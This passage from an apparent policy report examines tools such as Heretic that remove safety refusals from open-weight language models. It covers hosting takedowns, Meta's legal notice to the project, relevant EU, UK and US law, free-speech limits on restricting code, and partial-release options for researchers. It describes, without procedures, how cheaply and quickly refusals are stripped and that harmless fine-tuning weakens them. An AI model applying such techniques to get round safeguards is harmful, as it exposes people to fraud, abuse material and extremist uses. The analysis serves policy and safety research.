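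10a Labs concludes that acting on a few repackagers would affect availability more than acting on the same number of makers. This is probably right, but if Hugging Face had deleted every modified copy from the three largest repackagers, 3,959 copies from other accounts would have remained, along with all 3,471 originals. Anyone could then have compressed the originals again, which takes less skill than removing refusals.

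Deleting both the originals and the three accounts' copies would do more. If a model has two copies, each with a 52 percent chance of belonging to one of those accounts, both would disappear in about 27 percent of cases. If it has three, all would disappear in about 14 percent. Real copies aren't distributed so randomly, but popular models, which have the most copies, would usually be the hardest to remove.

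The one partial test of removal came when the second-largest repackager's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected data for its report. That repackager had made 936 copies, or 11 percent of the total. 10a Labs reports that copies of the models remain elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many, whether downloads fell, or whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the profile and models.

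A host also has to avoid removing harmless models. Another of the three accounts had published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted 364 as modified copies. Closing the account would therefore remove mostly ordinary models. Deleting only the modified copies would require a reliable way to identify them, and 30 percent of the results in 10a Labs' search were false matches.

Civitai's removal of image models gives some idea of how well a large takedown works. In May 2025 the model-sharing site banned models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which found that people had uploaded deleted models to Hugging Face. If all 5,000 models on Hugging Face came from Civitai, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared there. Others may have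 moved to different sites or private collections, so the remaining nine-tenths did not necessarily become unavailable. But many people had evidently not reposted their models on Hugging Face, the most obvious alternative.

A takedown can make models harder to find without making them disappear. Removing models from Ollama's library might affect casual users more than removing them from Hugging Face would. Losing the Dolphin models alone could inconvenience the makers of hundreds of applications. It would affect people with harmless projects as well as criminals, and a determined criminal could install a copy from somewhere else.

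### Meta's notice to Heretic

In May 2026 the Heretic project announced that it had received a legal notice from a company representing Meta, and had then withdrawn all models derived from Meta's Llama from the repositories it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises the project's statement, and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* adds that the notice came by email.

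The project withdrew modified models but not the program that made them. Neither account mentions a demand to withdraw the program, but the full demand is not public and both accounts rely on the project's version of events. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* suggests that Meta was probably enforcing its licence, but this is a guess.

Meta's terms do give it possible grounds. The Llama 4 policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, prohibits using the model with outside tools "designed to generate unlawful content or engage in unlawful or harmful conduct". Since Llama 3.2, Meta's use policies have also prohibited deliberately removing safety measures. But the terms vary between Llama models, and it is not known which models or terms the notice cited.

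Developers can enforce licences against only some modified models. Based on 10a Labs' figures, models derived from Llama and models derived from Alibaba's Qwen each make up roughly 30 percent of the repositories it counted. Alibaba released most Qwen models under a standard open-source licence, which lets people remove their safety behaviour. A developer could choose stricter terms for its next model, but it can't easily withdraw permission already given for an old one.

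A licence also works best against someone who wants to stay within the law. The Heretic project had a public identity and complied. Someone who posts models under a false name, or keeps them on a private computer, is much harder to find and sue.

Heretic responded to the notice by setting up an official copy of its code on a German hosting site and planning more. It also said it was developing ways to keep its models available without depending on one provider. So the notice removed the project's own Llama models but also led it to prepare for further removals. The project couldn't withdraw the many models made with its tool that were already on other people's accounts. Weidmann told the Financial Times that users had made more than 3,500 models, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

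Heretic's GitHub repository became a read-only archive on 28 November 2026, the day before Weidmann died. HeadTopics reports that the program's latest version is still available on two hosting sites, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change the code if they share it on the same terms.

The archived version of Heretic can still alter the models it supports. A new model with a different internal design may need new code, so the tool could become less useful if nobody else maintains it. Researchers could use this to check how much active development matters. If modified versions of new kinds of model appeared more slowly in 2027, while people kept altering older kinds at the same rate, the loss of maintenance would be a likely cause. If other developers took over, there might be no slowdown.

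### What existing and proposed laws cover

A legislature can regulate the software that removes refusals, the altered models, the sites that distribute them, or what people do with them. Most of the laws in the table were written for other purposes, and none clearly prohibits publishing a general removal tool.

| What the law regulates | Example | Effect on a general removal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Britain's proposed offence on generators of child abuse images | None, unless somebody makes or adapts the tool for that purpose |
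| Modified models | The EU AI Act's duties for people who modify models | The usual test excludes changes that need little computing |
| Hosting | The US requirement to remove sexual images published without consent | None, because it concerns images, not models or code |
| Use | Laws against fraud, hacking and terrorism | They punish the user, and the publisher only if he or she took part |

In the European Union, a person who modifies a general-purpose AI model can become a "provider", with legal duties for the change. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this applies only to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

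Removing refusals takes far less computation than that. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ in total, so the one-third threshold is about 2 × 10²⁴. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of altering a model of this size at less than five dollars. At two dollars an hour, five dollars pays for two and a half hours on a chip that can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or at most 9 × 10¹⁸ calculations. The threshold is more than 200,000 times higher.

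The Commission's underlying principle could still lead to a different answer, because removing refusals might considerably increase the systemic risk of a very capable model, even though it barely changes what the model can do. The guidelines are not binding, so a court or the Commission could decide that the amount of computing used is a poor test for this kind of change. Even then, the duties would fall on whoever altered the model. They would not apply to someone who only published Heretic, because it is a program for altering models, not a general-purpose model.

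The EU puts more responsibility on the original developers. Under its voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, developers should use safeguards that can withstand attacks, including harmful retraining, and consider how they plan to release the model. This is difficult for open-weight developers because such safeguards remain immature (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*, 2025).

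Britain has proposed a narrower rule about tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or other electronic material made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse. The maximum penalty would be five years in prison. The House of Lords was still considering the bill at the start of 2026. Such an offence takes effect only after royal assent and, often, a further order to bring it into force.

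This offence addresses a misuse that is already common. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for generating images of child sexual abuse with AI. Heretic alters language models and has no special connection with such images. Someone who adapted an image model to produce them could commit the offence, whatever software they used. The offence would not cover the written stories that the Financial Times obtained from an altered Gemma model, though other laws might.

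In November 2025 the government added a provision that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce illegal images. Without it, a tester who got a model to produce such an image could be committing a crime. Researchers without authorisation would still face that risk, so the provision helps established organisations most.

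No US federal law seems to prohibit removing a model's refusals or publishing software to do it. Federal laws against fraud and hacking still apply to people who use modified models. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. It requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but not to remove the models that made them.

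Members of Congress saw a demonstration of what altered models can do on 22 April 2026 (Battafarano, *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*). *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) describes the event as bipartisan and closed to the public. The committee repeated NCITE's finding that extremists are increasingly turning to uncensored models, although Tech Against Terrorism knew of only one extremist chatbot in October. NCITE gave lawmakers and their staff another demonstration shortly before the anniversary of the September 11 attacks (NCITE, 2026). No bill aimed at removal tools seems to have followed either event.

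Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a broader bill. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text by 14 September.

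As described, that bill would apply to developers of the most advanced models, not to people who publish tools or alter small models at home. It would prevent modification by letting the government block a model's release, since the public can't alter a model without its weights. This would be far more effective than trying to remove copies afterwards, but it would also deprive everyone of the original model. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies with models in this class, whereas many of the models that people modify come from China.

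California came closer to regulating altered models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. This duty would have extended to copies that other people had modified, unless the modifier used a very large amount of computing. Critics feared that this would discourage open release, and the governor vetoed the bill.

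### Free expression and rules about code

A law against publishing removal tools would face a serious First Amendment objection in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A research paper that describes how refusal works has an even clearer claim to protection, so a government could more easily restrict an automated tool than the finding it relies on.

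Protection for code isn't absolute. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did and not any ideas it expressed. That law bans tools made mainly to get round copy protection, and a legislature could try to write a similar ban for tools made mainly to remove refusals.

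The comparison is limited because copy protection has one function, whereas refusals cover many subjects, including political opinions that Chinese regulations may prohibit but Americans have a right to discuss. If the American government banned tools for removing refusals, it could end up protecting another government's political censorship. An American court would probably require a much stronger justification for that than for stopping people from copying films.

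Defining a removal tool is also difficult. A law covering any software able to remove refusals would include ordinary training software used by thousands of businesses. FAR.AI severely weakened a model's refusals by retraining it on harmless examples. A ban based on the author's purpose would be narrower, but authors could describe the same program as research software. Courts could look at how the author advertised the program and what else it does, which would tend to favour FAR.AI's measuring toolkit over a program that only removes refusals.

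Legislators can avoid most of these problems by regulating conduct. A law against helping someone commit fraud doesn't require a judge to decide whether a program expresses an idea. But such a law usually applies only after somebody has committed or attempted a crime, and fraud victims may never recover their money. Laws about the most harmful specialised tools, such as the British proposal, fall somewhere between regulating conduct and restricting publication.

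The DeCSS case also shows that a program can stay in circulation after a court bans it. Opponents of the ban copied DeCSS to many other websites and printed its code on T-shirts. The order still prevented respectable companies from building a business on the program. A ban on removal tools might similarly discourage companies such as Abliteration.ai while having little effect on hobbyists who already have the code.

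### Releasing part of a tool

Authors have options between publishing a finished tool and publishing nothing. These differ in whom they exclude and in how much they still achieve after somebody else has published an equivalent.

| Approach | Who is excluded | Who decides | Use once equivalents are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without code | People who can't turn a description into software | The author, and sometimes a journal or conference | Prevents very little misuse |
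| Delayed release | Everyone, until a date or condition | The author | Little, unless the new tool is clearly better |
| Vetted access | People who don't meet the conditions or can't prove that they do | The author, a company or a public body | Can still protect a stronger tool, or data that nobody else has |
| Model without refusals, supplied by its developer | Anyone the developer turns away | The developer | Considerable for closed models, small for open-weight ones |
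| Legal protection for testing | People who break the rules for good-faith research | A company or legislature | Still useful, because it reduces legal risk instead of restricting access |

Publishing a paper without code lets specialists examine an idea and stops people without technical skill from using it immediately, but it also makes the result harder to reproduce. OpenAI took a similar approach with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. The protection lasts only until someone writes the software, and AI models that are good at programming will probably make that happen sooner. For methods that Heretic already automates, omitting the code from a new paper would inconvenience researchers more than criminals.

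Delayed release gives the maker of ordinary software time to fix a flaw, but it can't protect models already downloaded. It could still help if the author used the time to show the tool to developers before they released their next models, or if the delay kept people from altering a new model in its first weeks. But Weidmann told the Financial Times that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, The Irish Times reports. Once a tool works that quickly, a later author gains almost nothing by delaying release.

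With vetted access, only approved researchers get the working tool. The provider might ask for a named institution, a research plan and a promise not to share the software. This would suit a government institute, but would exclude many students, hobbyists and researchers in countries the provider distrusts. An independent body should decide who gets access where possible, so that a company can't choose who scrutinises it.

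Vetting also fails if one approved person shares the files. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A tool is much smaller than a model, so it is easier to pass on. The provider could run the tool on its own computers and return only the results, which would prevent copying but also stop researchers from examining the tool closely. That effort makes sense for a method that works much better than Heretic, but not for another version of what Heretic already does.

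A developer can also give testers a version of its model that it never trained to refuse, or whose refusals it has removed. The testers then don't need a removal tool, and they can study the model's knowledge without wondering whether a poorly done alteration damaged it. This is especially useful for closed models, whose weights outsiders can't alter. Outsiders can make their own version of an open-weight model, though the developer's version might be a fairer test.

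The drawback is that the developer decides who gets the model and which version. Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to give the model to any tester an independent institute approves.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms discourage independent safety research, because the testing it requires can look like misuse. They propose that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and that companies stop suspending these researchers' accounts. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies.

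This proposal was mainly about models that companies provide through accounts, but researchers face the same problem with open-weight models. A researcher who removes Llama's refusals to test a new defence may be breaking Meta's terms, even if she never shares the result. Meta could promise not to enforce those terms against private research while still objecting to the public release of altered models. That would protect studies like FAR.AI's, and Meta would give up very little.

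A company's promise, however, can't protect a researcher from criminal law, which is why Britain proposed authorised testing for child abuse images. Nor does it provide the computing power or closed model weights that a test may require. Legislators could protect researchers more reliably by writing an exception into any new law on removal tools, on condition that researchers keep altered models secure and report serious weaknesses. If the exception covered only people at approved institutions, it would leave out independent researchers, who are the least able to pay for a lawyer.
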